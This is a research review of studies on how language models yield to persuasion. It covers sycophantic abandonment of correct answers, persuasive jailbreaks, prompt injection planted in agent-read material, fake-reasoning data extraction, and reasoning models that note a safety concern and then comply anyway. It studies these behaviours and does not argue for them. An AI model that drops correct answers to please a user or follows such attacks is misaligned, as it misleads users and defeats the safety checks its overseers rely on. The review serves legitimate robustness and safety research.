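Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, tested whether models could be talked out of correct answers and into correct ones. Their test, DuET-PD, uses multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and from a safety benchmark in which one option is safe. A model received three misleading messages if it first answered correctly, and three correct ones if it didn't. Six versions of the messages stated an answer and added an appeal, each based on a different technique from the 2024 list of 40. A seventh version only repeated the answer. After each message, the researchers asked the original question again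 but kept this check out of the conversation history.

The table gives the results after three messages, averaged over the seven versions. Open models have 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Model | Knowledge: right at the start | Knowledge: right answers given up | Knowledge: wrong answers corrected | Safety: right answers given up | Safety: wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56% | 51% | 85% | 12% | 26% |
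| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 71% | 96% | 24% | 64% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 42% | 86% | 95% | 27% | 61% |
| Qwen2 7B | 40% | 68% | 85% | 44% | 33% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 40% | 90% | 98% | 75% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37% | 97% | 99% | 94% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36% | 95% | 98% | 81% | 91% |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 32% | 83% | 95% | 67% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 24% | 73% | 88% | 46% | 28% |

GPT-4o, the most capable model, kept the largest share of its correct answers. It answered 55.9% of the knowledge questions correctly at the start and lost 51.1% of those correct answers after misleading persuasion, which left its accuracy at 0.559 × (1 − 0.511) ≈ 27%. Tan and colleagues stress how low this final accuracy is, but it also counts the questions GPT-4o got wrong at the start.

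Models that started with higher accuracy on the knowledge questions tended to keep a larger share of their right answers, with a rank correlation of 0.48 across the nine models. With so few models, a correlation below about 0.7 could plausibly be due to chance. Among the seven open models the correlation is roughly zero, so the trend comes from the two GPT models.

Llama 3.1, Mistral v0.3 and Qwen2.5 all gave up more correct answers than their predecessors of the same size, on both the knowledge and the safety questions. Tan and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences has made newer models more agreeable. If "more capable" means newer, the result supports the claim that more capable models are easier to persuade. But Qwen2.5 was initially no more accurate than Qwen2 on the knowledge questions, though it was much more accurate on the safety questions. In most cases the newer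 versions also accepted more valid corrections, so they may change their answers more readily in general.

Tan and colleagues also describe a trade-off in which more capable models become stubborn. They base this on GPT-4o, which accepted fewer valid corrections than most of the other models. But Qwen2 7B accepted just as few on the knowledge questions, so the evidence linking stubbornness to capability is weak.

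### Do stronger models respond more to reasons?

Comparing the persuasion techniques helps test the idea that stronger models give way because they understand arguments better. On average, the two GPT models gave up 32.2% of their correct answers when the user only repeated the wrong one, and 40.9% when the user cited evidence. Logical appeals and endorsements by an authority worked almost as well. The open models gave up 76.0% under repetition, 74.0% under evidence, and about 66% under emotional appeals.

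The stronger models resisted better overall, but adding reasons increased the pressure on them and not on the weaker models. This result contradicts the earlier claim about level and supports the one about the persuasion effect. The comparison is narrow because both stronger models came from OpenAI and GPT-4o mini wrote most of the messages.

*Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) tested several models from the same family and found the reverse. Each model was shown a conflicting answer from another model, sometimes alone and sometimes with that model's full reasoning. This table shows how often models gave up correct answers.

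| Model | Answer only | With full reasoning | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.1% | 23.5% | +13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.9% | 20.8% | +13.9 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 16.5% | 66.5% | +50.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.6% | 49.6% | +16.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 24.1% | 66.7% | +42.6 |

Here the reasoning had the largest effect on the smallest model in each family. Kim and Khashabi note that weaker models tended to face stronger challengers, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the smaller models understood the arguments well enough to be swayed by them.

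The two studies may disagree because their bare assertions differed in force. Kim and Khashabi's answer-only challenge neutrally asked the model to assess an answer given only as a letter. When they had the user flatly state what the answer should be, without giving a reason, GPT-4.1 nano abandoned 88.3% of its correct answers and GPT-4.1 abandoned 46.6%. If a weak model already gives in to a blunt assertion, adding an argument can have little further effect.

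### A small model that held firmer than a large one

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes-or-no questions about general facts, medicine and whether a text was hateful. They kept only questions that GPT-4o had answered with at least 95% confidence, then had the same model write up to four rounds of misleading messages. Their robustness score is the share of questions on which persuasion did not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

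| Model | General facts | Medicine | Hate speech | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 84.0% | 42.9% | 88.2% | 71.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.9% | 28.8% | 61.1% | 49.3% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 60.7% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 32.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 45.3% | 12.7% | 7.2% | 21.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 8.9% | 4.7% | 45.5% | 19.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.3% | 1.5% | 4.7% | 3.5% |

The smallest model was almost always persuaded, usually after the first message. But Qwen2.5 7B was 16.8 points more robust than the 72B version. Huang and colleagues find this striking because the two models share an architecture and training data. They suggest that larger models may receive more training that makes them agreeable.

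Most of the reversal comes from the hate-speech questions, which the researchers describe as subjective. The small model led by 41.5 points on those, while the 72B model was slightly more robust on general facts. When Huang and colleagues asked models to state their confidence with each answer, the small model's robustness on hate speech fell from 61.1% to 4.9%, so its lead there could have been at most 4.9 points.

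As the paper defines it, the robustness score would also count questions a model got wrong from the start in its favor, which could inflate a weaker model's score. The reported scores probably weren't calculated this way, because Llama 3.2 3B scored 1.5% on medicine, and under that definition it would have needed to get at least 98.5% of the answers right at first.

Training again changed which model was more robust. Huang and colleagues trained each model on 400 examples in which it had given in. On a separate set of examples, this raised the 72B model's robustness from 33.1% to 63.1%, but the 7B model's only from 39.2% to 41.4%.

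### Sycophancy, then and now

Early work found that sycophancy grew with model size. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) cites a 2022 study by Perez and colleagues as part of the evidence. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) put that study's questions about politics, philosophy and research on language to Google's PaLM models, after telling them what the user thought. Agreement with the user rose by 19.8% from 8 billion to 62 billion parameters, and by a further 10.0% at 540 billion. Ren and colleagues later found that sycophancy increased with capability across their 26 open models.

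Perez and colleagues had also found that human-feedback training increased sycophancy in Anthropic models of up to 52 billion parameters. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) followed the training of the 52-billion-parameter model and found that some forms of sycophancy grew, but the model's tendency to repeat the user's mistakes showed no clear trend. According to the mathematical analysis in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, training increases agreement if agreeable replies are overrepresented among those that earn high rewards.

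The early questions mostly asked for opinions, so a model that agreed with the user wasn't giving up a right answer. In *Beyond the Sycophancy Score*, Yang, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested eight current models from eight developers, with reasoning switched off, and had a user push a fixed answer three times. The models adopted the user's answer in 1.3% of conversations about easily checked facts, but endorsed the user's choice in 77.0% of conversations about personal choices.

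Yang and colleagues used logic puzzles to vary how hard a claim is to check. They asked two questions about each puzzle, with the same clues. For one question, a single clue ruled out the wrong answer that the user was pushing. For the other, the model had to combine at least four clues to rule it out. Models adopted the wrong answer 6.4% of the time when one clue was enough and 48.0% of the time when they needed 12 or 16.

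Yang and colleagues then separated the harder puzzles that each model could reliably solve from those it couldn't. The models conceded in 3.5% of conversations about puzzles they could solve and 35.5% of conversations about puzzles they couldn't. Most of the apparent cases of a model abandoning a correct answer were therefore cases of a model following a confident user on a puzzle it couldn't reliably solve. Persuasive wording didn't help. Plain repetition succeeded 15.0% of the time, slightly more often than fallacious arguments or emotional appeals.

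This suggests that greater capability protects a model's factual answers by letting it check more claims. It also helps explain why GPT-4o mini kept most of its answers to Huang and colleagues' general questions but gave up 71% of its right answers in DuET-PD, where most of the questions were already too hard for it. University of Arizona News' *Study* reports a similar pattern in seven older models, which all gave way more on obscure topics. GPT-3.5 was the most likely to affirm repeated falsehoods and Claude 3.5 Sonnet the least. The Arizona team rated DeepSeek-R1 the most persuadable, but mainly because it often replied with sarcasm that they couldn't reliably interpret.

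Recent comparisons by size mostly favour larger models. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) found that resistance to sycophancy grew with size across five Qwen models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, and *SycoPhantasy* (2026) found the same in small models that read images. However, in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), OpenAI's o3 gave up right answers more often than GPT-4.1 (18.0% versus 13.0%). The paper's explanation is that GPT-4.1 was already so inclined to accept statements as true that this tendency could not increase much.

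### Arguments with no agreed answer

In legal disputes, a weak model can seem hard to persuade for the wrong reason. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) tested 20 model set-ups on 15 appeals on which the judges had disagreed. They first asked each model to decide a case from the facts, then asked again with an argument for the other side.

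Larger models usually changed their decisions much less often. At the higher reasoning settings, Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched in 11% of trials and the smaller Haiku 4.5 in 44%, while GPT-5.1 switched in 17% and GPT-5 nano in 70%. Qwen3 was an exception, with the 32B model switching in 93% of trials and the 8B model in 72%. When models were shown their own earlier decisions, Sonnet's rate rose to 55%, and the larger Qwen3 model switched less often than the smaller one.

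The pattern was less clear when two advocates argued opposite sides. Suttle and Lillis measured how much a model's decision depended on which advocate was better. GPT-5 nano with minimal reasoning was the hardest of the 20 set-ups to persuade by this measure. But swapping the order of the two arguments changed its decision in 58% of trials, compared with 11% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It seems to have been hard to persuade because it failed to identify the better argument.

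### Do facts and safety go together?

DuET-PD partly tests whether models that give up correct answers on knowledge questions also do so on safety questions, because it used the same persuasion techniques on the same models for both. Ranking the models by the share of correct answers they gave up produces a similar order on the two sets, with a rank correlation of 0.87. Only Gemma 2's rank differs much, from sixth firmest on knowledge to third firmest on safety.

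The rankings also agree for current models. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user defend false assumptions and stereotypes for up to 25 turns, adapting to each reply. Four leading commercial models came out in the same order on both. Collapse rates ran from 65% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 97% for Gemini 3.1 Pro on false assumptions, and from 20% to 62% on stereotypes. These rates are far higher than Yang and colleagues found for easy facts, partly because the user adapted. On DeepSeek V4 Pro, the collapse rate within five turns was 20% with a fixed script and 50% with the adaptive user.

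Tang and colleagues attribute the models' firmer stance on stereotypes to safety training, which penalises endorsing them, whereas no equivalent training teaches models to defend facts. They also found that when a model abandoned a correct position, its written reasoning usually still contained that position. Models persuaded into unsafe answers can likewise retain information that the request is harmful, so a learned preference for pleasing the user may cause both failures.

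Training can protect a model's right answers more on safety questions than on knowledge questions. Tan and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to reject misleading arguments and accept valid ones. The share of right answers it gave up fell from 94% to 14% on safety questions, but only from 97% to 74% on knowledge questions. A version trained only to resist gave up less than 1% of its right answers on safety questions, but it accepted just 1.2% of valid corrections. In nine models, *Perturbation Probing* found that the internal directions for sycophancy and safety had an average similarity of 0.37, so they overlap only in part.

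The safety questions in DuET-PD also ask a model to choose a safe option rather than refuse a request, and the choice of task can reverse which of two models appears easier to persuade. GPT-4o gave up 12% of its safe answers in DuET-PD, while Llama 3 8B gave up 81%. But in SORRY-Bench, GPT-4o fulfilled far more unsafe instructions under persuasion than Llama 3 8B did. The ability to pick a safe answer evidently doesn't make a model refuse an unsafe request. A more capable model also can't check most excuses for such a request the way it can check a fact.

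## Does reasoning before answering protect a model?

Since late 2024, much of the gain in capability has come from reasoning models, which write out intermediate thinking (a "chain of thought") before they answer. Users can often set how long a model thinks, or switch its thinking off. Researchers can therefore vary one kind of capability while keeping the model and its safety training the same, which isn't possible when comparing different models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

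Reasoning before answering does not fully protect a model, since all three models in the larger Wharton study did so and still gave in to persuasion. It is unclear whether they would have given in more or less often without reasoning.

### How thinking could help or hurt

A model that answers immediately more or less has to choose between helping and refusing in its first few words. If it reasons first, it can work out what a request is for, identify a tactic such as flattery, recall its rules, and consider that an excuse proves little because anyone can type one.

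OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) includes an example of reasoning helping to protect a model. A user sent o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, an encoded request for help hiding payments from the police and told it not to reveal the decoded message. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the request, noted that the user was trying to trick it, compared the request with OpenAI's policies and decided to refuse.

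But reasoning can also lead a model to comply with an unsafe request. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) gives an example from Qwen3-4B, a small model whose thinking mode can be turned on or off. When asked for a very risky trading strategy that ignored the risks, the model refused with thinking off, but reasoned towards helping with it on.

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) tested two small models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, after training them to reason. When the models thought at length about a harmful request, they gave a harmful answer about 40% of the time. In 67% of those cases, the chain of thought had explicitly mentioned a safety or ethical concern. The models seem to have noticed the problem and answered anyway, which fits the idea that helpfulness was competing with refusal.

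The same study found that answers were far more likely to be harmful when the models thought at length. Differences between the requests may explain some of that gap, because the models didn't think at length about every request and may have refused the most obviously harmful ones at once. But after training designed to preserve safety, the 3-billion-parameter model thought at length about every request, and the harmful share of its answers after long thinking fell from 42% to 10%.

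### OpenAI's tests of longer thinking

Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025), in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, tested whether o1-preview and o1-mini resisted attacks better when they thought for longer. They gave the models no extra training against the attacks. In the simplest tests, a model had to solve a maths problem and ignore a marked block of text, where an attacker tried to make it give a particular wrong answer. When the model thought for long enough, the attacks' success rate usually fell towards zero.

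In some of these tests, the attack succeeded more often and then less often as the model did more thinking. When the attacker wanted the right answer multiplied by seven, a model that thought very little failed to follow the attacker's pattern. With somewhat more thinking, it could follow the pattern and often did. With more still, it ignored the attack. This is the rise and fall described earlier, but within a single model.

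Longer thinking also helped against 35 published jailbreaks, which the researchers combined with 60 harmful requests. They scored only the worst tenth of the answers to each request, and those answers became safer almost steadily as the models thought longer. The score covers only harmful requests, so it doesn't show whether the models also began to refuse harmless ones more often.

The attacks by humans are the closest evidence to persuasion, because the attackers could try any approach. Forty testers attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking without knowing which level they faced. They collected 20 successful prompts at each level, then tested each level with the 80 prompts from the other four.

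| | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| Success rate of prompts from other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

The testers needed about twice as many attempts at the highest thinking level as at the lowest. The gap of nearly 12 attempts is probably real but could be much smaller, since its margin of error is about 11 with 20 successes per level, assuming the attempts were independent. The second row may exaggerate the benefit of thinking, because the prompts tried at level 5 all came from lower levels, where the model was easier to break, while those tried at level 1 had already worked when the model was thinking more.

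Longer thinking did little against one attack that is highly relevant to persuasion. An attacker model could rewrite a harmful request up to 25 times, learning from each failure. It usually succeeded within a few attempts, however long the target model thought. Often the rewrite removed any sign of bad intent, so OpenAI's policies might well have allowed an answer. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute this result to a mismatch between those policies and the judge, which compared the answer with the original request.

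Even when a model reasons well, its answer can still help an attacker. More thinking can expose an excuse that contradicts itself or doesn't fit the request, but it can't reveal facts about the user that the conversation doesn't contain. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who may apply a clear law better with more time but still has trouble with a vague one.

They also found that an attacker could sometimes make a model think less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview. At all but the lowest setting, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases with the most thinking than in typical ones. The extra thinking may not have caused this, since confusing prompts may lead to both long thinking and mistakes.

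### Teaching a model to reason about its rules

Reasoning about safety rules only helps if the model has learned them. In ordinary safety training, a model sees examples of good and bad answers and has to infer the rules from them. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI used for its o-series models, teaches the model the text of the rules and trains it to apply them.

OpenAI begins with a reasoning model trained only to be helpful. It gives this model the relevant safety rules along with each request, and collects chains of thought that refer to the rules. It then removes the rules from the prompts and trains the model on the remaining text, so the model has to learn to recall the rules. Finally, in reinforcement learning, a second model that is given the rules helps grade the answers.

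OpenAI reported that o1 resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and also refused fewer harmless requests. A model can't achieve both just by refusing more often. But o1 differed from the other models in both its general training and its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much of the gain came from reasoning about rules.

Later work suggests that a model needs good training for thinking to protect it. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra thinking adds more robustness to models that are already robust, and that model size doesn't explain the pattern. It hypothesizes that thinking helps more when the parts of an attack resemble what the model saw in training. If that is right, thinking should help least against kinds of persuasion that safety training never covered. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026)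 attributes unsafe behaviour in reasoning models to the base model, which would mean that behaviour learned earlier can survive deliberative alignment.

### The same model with thinking on and off

Comparisons between different models make reasoning look very protective, but they don't isolate its effect. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), attacks over several turns succeeded on 97 of 100 harmful tasks with Kimi K2, an open Chinese model, and on 42 with Kimi K2 Thinking, a separate model that may also have had better safety training.

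In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) challenged nine reasoning models' correct answers to factual questions eight times in a row. Eight of the models were more consistent than GPT-4o, but GPT-4o is an older model, so here too the difference may not come from reasoning. The exception, Claude 4.5, had the highest accuracy before the challenges and the lowest average accuracy during them.

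Reasoning models can initially be less inclined to accept statements as true, yet no less affected by pressure. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* reports an initial acceptance rate of 49.7% for reasoning models and 69.8% for other models. Pressure raised the rate by about 11 percentage points in both groups.

*Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) scored models on a conversational quality it calls "warm restraint". Switching on thinking in 11 models made three significantly better and none significantly worse. Yet separately trained reasoning models sometimes scored much worse than their chat counterparts, so comparing only those pairs could misleadingly suggest that reasoning is harmful.

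Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, compared models' refusals with and without thinking. They gave four fairly small open models 2,500 harmful and 2,885 harmless prompts, and collected 32 answers to each prompt in each condition. For 70% to 97% of the prompts, depending on the model and the prompt set, thinking did not change whether the majority of answers were refusals.

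When thinking changed the outcome, it mostly reduced one kind of mistake but increased another. Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to comply more with both harmful and harmless requests, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b tended to refuse more of both. No model improved on both kinds of request. gpt-oss-20b may have differed because OpenAI trains its models to consult safety rules, but the experiment didn't test that.

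Ri and colleagues also found that the outcome was largely settled before the visible thinking began. A simple classifier used a model's activations at the first token of its thinking to predict refusal or compliance with 76% to 88% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. When they cut each chain of thought off after a fifth of its length and sampled eight answers from that point, the eight nearly always agreed. When the text switched between reasons to help and reasons to refuse, the answer was already almost fixed about 74% of the time.

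These results show that a chain of thought can read like careful deliberation and still have little effect on the answer. They don't refute the o1 tests, which used different models and attacks. An early decision may also still be sound, since many requests are easy to classify.

There still seems to be no study that directly tests this for persuasion by sending the same model persuasive harmful requests and matched controls, with thinking on and off. The nearest substitute is *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which measured how much a source influenced a model when the source looked plausible and when it was presented minimally. The table shows the difference between the two influence scores when no other source agreed.

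| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.11 | 0.24 |

Thinking made a convincing presentation more influential on three of the four models, though only Qwen3's score changed much. With or without thinking, the presentation swayed the two larger Claude models more than Haiku, which fits the original explanation of the GPT-4 result. It can be sensible to give more weight to a source that describes its methods well, but none of the models gave noticeably less weight to a source with impossible statistics than to one with valid statistics, and thinking didn't change that.

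Other tests that vary only the amount of thinking give mixed results. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) examined how an instruction to pursue profit affected models' judgement. In a small preliminary experiment on o4-mini, the effect was about 20 percentage points at low and normal reasoning effort and 3 at high effort.

*HireWatch* (2026), which tests whether models follow US employment law under pressure, found evidence that reasoning may not protect a model. Its main score, ISR, was low when models were given only the job context. Under a policy memo, adding a little thinking raised the score by a median of 6 points on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16 on Qwen3 235B, which suggests that thinking made them follow the memo more. Thinking may lead a model to give more weight to whatever it has been told, whether that is a safety rule or a manager's instruction.

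Reasoning before answering also does not reliably remove biases in judgement. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) gave models from four families up to 8,192 tokens for reasoning, and longer reasoning did not reliably reduce any model's bias.

The benefit of more reasoning can be small against a strong attacker. *Climbing the Hill* (2026) trained a model to plant instructions in material that AI agents read, then used it against GPT-5.6 Terra. Single attempts succeeded 19.4% of the time at low reasoning effort, 18.3% at medium and 17.6% at high. With ten attempts, the rates were 48.4%, 45.0% and 43.6%. The improvement was far smaller than in the best results from o1.

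### When the persuader thinks too

An attacker can also use a reasoning model. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) had seven models try to persuade one another. On factual questions, the persuader argued for a wrong option after the target had answered correctly. Three of the models could either think first or answer directly.

When persuaders included their chain of thought in the message, their success rate rose by an average of 21 percentage points. Thinking didn't reliably help when they sent only their argument. The success rate fell by 8.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.4 for Qwen3 32B, and rose by 1.7 for Hunyuan 7B.

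Targets that thought before answering adopted the wrong answer less often, by an average of 3.4 points when the persuader kept its thinking private and 10.4 points when the persuader showed it. Thinking therefore helped most when the message was most persuasive, but even then the reduction was only about half as large as the advantage the persuader gained by showing its thinking.

To find out why the extra text worked, Zhao and colleagues replaced the chain of thought with padding, random tokens or a repeated conclusion, each as long as the original.

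| Added to the argument | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.3% |
| The persuader's own thinking | 65.8% |
| Meaningless padding | 62.3% |
| Random tokens | 61.6% |
| The conclusion, repeated | 70.9% |
| Another model's thinking on the question | 32.4% |

Meaningless padding produced most of the gain in persuasiveness, and repetition did better than real reasoning, so the target models weren't persuaded mainly because they understood a good argument. Content still mattered, because thinking that didn't match the argument made it less persuasive than no thinking. Models with weaker mathematical ability were easier to persuade overall, contrary to the claim that more capable models are easier to persuade.

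The questions were factual, so a target model could use its thinking to check the answer. The correct option was also always A and the wrong one always D. When the researchers swapped the two, the rates changed, but the pattern across models stayed the same.

### When the pressure reaches the reasoning

Reasoning protects a model less if pressure from the user distorts the reasoning itself. *Talked Out of the Truth* (2026) tested for this in models that read images as well as text. When the user stated a wrong answer, Gemini 3 Flash, the most robust model, adopted it in its chain of thought in 31% of cases, and GPT-5.4 Mini, the least robust, did so in 79%.

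Longer thinking also creates more text that can contain something harmful. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) confirmed that small open models can resist attacks better when they think for longer, as o1 can. But when the intermediate reasoning steps were accessible rather than hidden, more thinking consistently made the models less robust.

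Longer reasoning could make a model more likely to reveal something harmful, even if its final answer is always a refusal. Suppose each reasoning step has a 0.1% chance of revealing something harmful, independently of the others. The chance of at least one such step is then about 10% over 100 steps and 63% over 1,000.

*I Think, Therefore I Attack* (2026) used fake reasoning to get models to disclose protected data. It counted an attack as successful if the data appeared in either the model's reasoning or its reply. The attack succeeded in 10% to 14% of runs on two recent Qwen models.

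The clearest case of larger models doing worse comes from Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*. They tested what happens when harmful text appears within a model's own thinking. In all three model families, which ranged from 7 to 70 billion parameters, the smallest model was the most robust and the most likely to return to the user's harmless question.

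The larger models could recognise irrelevant thoughts but still followed them. When Yang and colleagues asked models directly whether a thought was helpful, larger ones usually judged better. But when a short irrelevant thought appeared in the models' own thinking on ordinary problems, the smallest model in one family scored 1.3 times as high as the largest. The researchers read 30 of the largest model's failures. In 29 of them, the model stopped to reconsider at least once, but it only checked details and never noticed that it was working on the wrong question.

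This is inverse scaling with model size, and it resembles the results for many-shot jailbreaking. But in the one model family for which Yang and colleagues report the comparison, larger models resisted better when nearly the same attack text came in the user's message, where a persuasive request would normally be.

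## Does safety training keep up as models grow?

Thinking for longer helps only if a model has learned what to refuse, so it matters whether safety training improves as fast as the models do. "Keeping up" could mean three things, and a developer can achieve one but not another. The first is that the same amount of training makes a large model at least as safe as a small one. The second is that a model trained against known attacks also resists new ones, such as an unfamiliar persuasive argument. The third is that the resources needed to defend a model grow no faster than those needed to attack it.

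### An early result in favour of size

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 people to try to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. The attackers made 38,961 attempts on Anthropic models with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. There were four versions at each size:

- a plain language model with one example conversation in its prompt
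- the same model with 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a version that wrote 16 replies and kept the two that a scoring model rated least harmful
- a version trained with human feedback to earn high ratings from the same kind of scoring model

The models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, while the other three versions showed no trend. The 14 examples made little difference at any size. Picking the best of 16 replies gave the most protection overall, though the researchers thought this was partly because those replies tended to be evasive.

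This suggests that the same training method can improve safety more in a larger model. But the trend appears on only one of the study's two measures, the scoring model's harmlessness ratings. The feedback-trained models had learned to maximise those ratings, so the larger ones may simply have become better at getting high ratings. On the other measure, attackers rated their own success from 0 to 4, and their ratings showed no clear trend with size for any version.

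The attackers' ratings have their own weakness, because people disagreed about what counted as success, and this noise could hide a real trend. When three reviewers rated 1,000 of the conversations, agreement among them and the attacker was only 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The scoring model also grew with the model it trained. The 52-billion-parameter assistant was trained using a 52-billion-parameter scoring model, so its extra safety could have come from better scoring. Finally, the attackers missed some weaknesses. Anthropic's own staff found that role-play worked on the feedback-trained model, but the released data contain no role-play attacks.

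### Larger models learn from fewer examples

Three sizes are too few to establish a trend. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) tested ten models from the open Pythia family, ranging from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and several sizes of Qwen2.5 up to 14 billion. In most tests, the models sorted text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email, and the attacker added a string of tokens to the text to change the model's classification.

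Even tiny models can classify texts, so the researchers could test a wide range of sizes. They counted only texts that a model had classified correctly before the attack, so a weak model couldn't look safe just because it lacked skill.

Size did not reliably protect models that had no training against attacks. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters did worse than one about 50 times smaller. When the task was to say which of two words was longer, size made no difference.

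Qwen2.5's chat models, which had received safety training, did become steadily more robust with size when the attacker asked harmful questions. Howe and colleagues think the safety training explains the contrast, because larger models learn more from each training example.

They tested that idea with adversarial training. In each round, they attacked the current version of a model, added 200 of the attacked texts to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and clean data. On several tasks, this cut the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20% within five rounds.

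Larger models needed fewer rounds of safety training to reach the same level of robustness, but each round took more computation, and the total was greater than for small models. Safety training therefore kept up with model size in the number of examples needed, but not in computation. For persuasion, the number of examples may matter more, since good persuasive attacks are harder to produce automatically than random strings.

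### When both sides spend more

Howe and colleagues also compared what each side has to spend. Suppose a developer spends *D* on adversarial training, and an attacker then needs to spend *A* to succeed 2% of the time. On the spam task, the relationship was roughly

*A* = *k* × *D*^*s*,

where *s* was below 1 at every model size. If *s* were one half, for example, a developer who spent 1,000 times as much on training would raise the attacker's cost only about 32-fold. If both budgets grow at the same rate, the attacker gains. Against a type of attack that the training had not covered, the developer got even less for the money.

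The other number, *k*, tended to rise with model size when the researchers measured both budgets as shares of the computation used in pretraining. If this trend continues, a developer who keeps making models larger and training them against attacks could eventually gain the advantage. The attacker had the advantage at every size the researchers tested.

The developer trains the model once, while the attacker in this experiment had to repeat the attack for every text, because each one needed its own string. This puts the attacker in a weaker position than the formula suggests.

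Persuasive prompts give defenders less of that benefit because they take little time and computation and can be reused. Xu and colleagues measured the tokens and time that 13 attacks used against Llama 3 8B. Persuasive adversarial prompts (PAPs) took about 14,000 tokens and 48 seconds on average, compared with 444,000 tokens and 11 minutes for the most resource-intensive attack, an automated search. Persuasive prompts written for one model also worked about 90% as often, on average, on other models. Those models had between 3 and 27 billion parameters, so the figure may be lower for the best-defended systems.

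### Why training against one attack can miss persuasion

Howe and colleagues trained models to resist attack strings placed at the end of a text, then tested them with the strings in other positions. When the string came 90% of the way through the text, large models kept most of their protection and small ones kept less. When it came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Larger models seem to generalise better from their safety training, but only to attacks fairly similar to the ones they were trained on.

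Persuasive requests differ from gibberish strings in style as well as position. Nobody types a gibberish string by accident, so a model can learn to treat one as a warning sign without turning away honest users. But persuasive requests are fluent and resemble honest users' messages, so a model that learned to refuse them by their style would also refuse some honest requests.

Zeng and colleagues found that persuasion worked on Llama-2 7B far more often than the gibberish suffixes did, and that two older automated attacks failed on every request. All three automated attacks had direct access to the model's internals, while persuasion had none. The researchers suggest that Meta had prepared the model for algorithmic attacks and underestimated the risk from ordinary conversation.

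Xu and colleagues ran the same attacks on ten newer and older models. The table compares persuasion with an attack that automatically varies jailbreak templates. The last column gives the average across all 13 attacks.

| Model | ASR, varied templates | ASR, persuasion | ASR, average of 13 attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.5% | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 56.0% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 88.5% | 63.5% | 61.6% |
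| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 92.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 15.5% | 61.5% | 35.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.0% | 60.0% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.0% | 39.0% | 41.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 64.0% | 33.5% | 23.6% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1.0% | 15.0% | 23.2% |
| o1-mini | 9.0% | 10.0% | 16.8% |

Qwen2.5-Max is much more capable than Qwen2.5 7B. Its attack success rate was 72 percentage points lower for templates but only 13.5 points lower for persuasion. Whatever Alibaba, its developer, did to protect it from templates was much less effective against persuasion. The later Qwen3 235B was more vulnerable than Qwen2.5-Max to both attacks, so protection can also weaken between releases.

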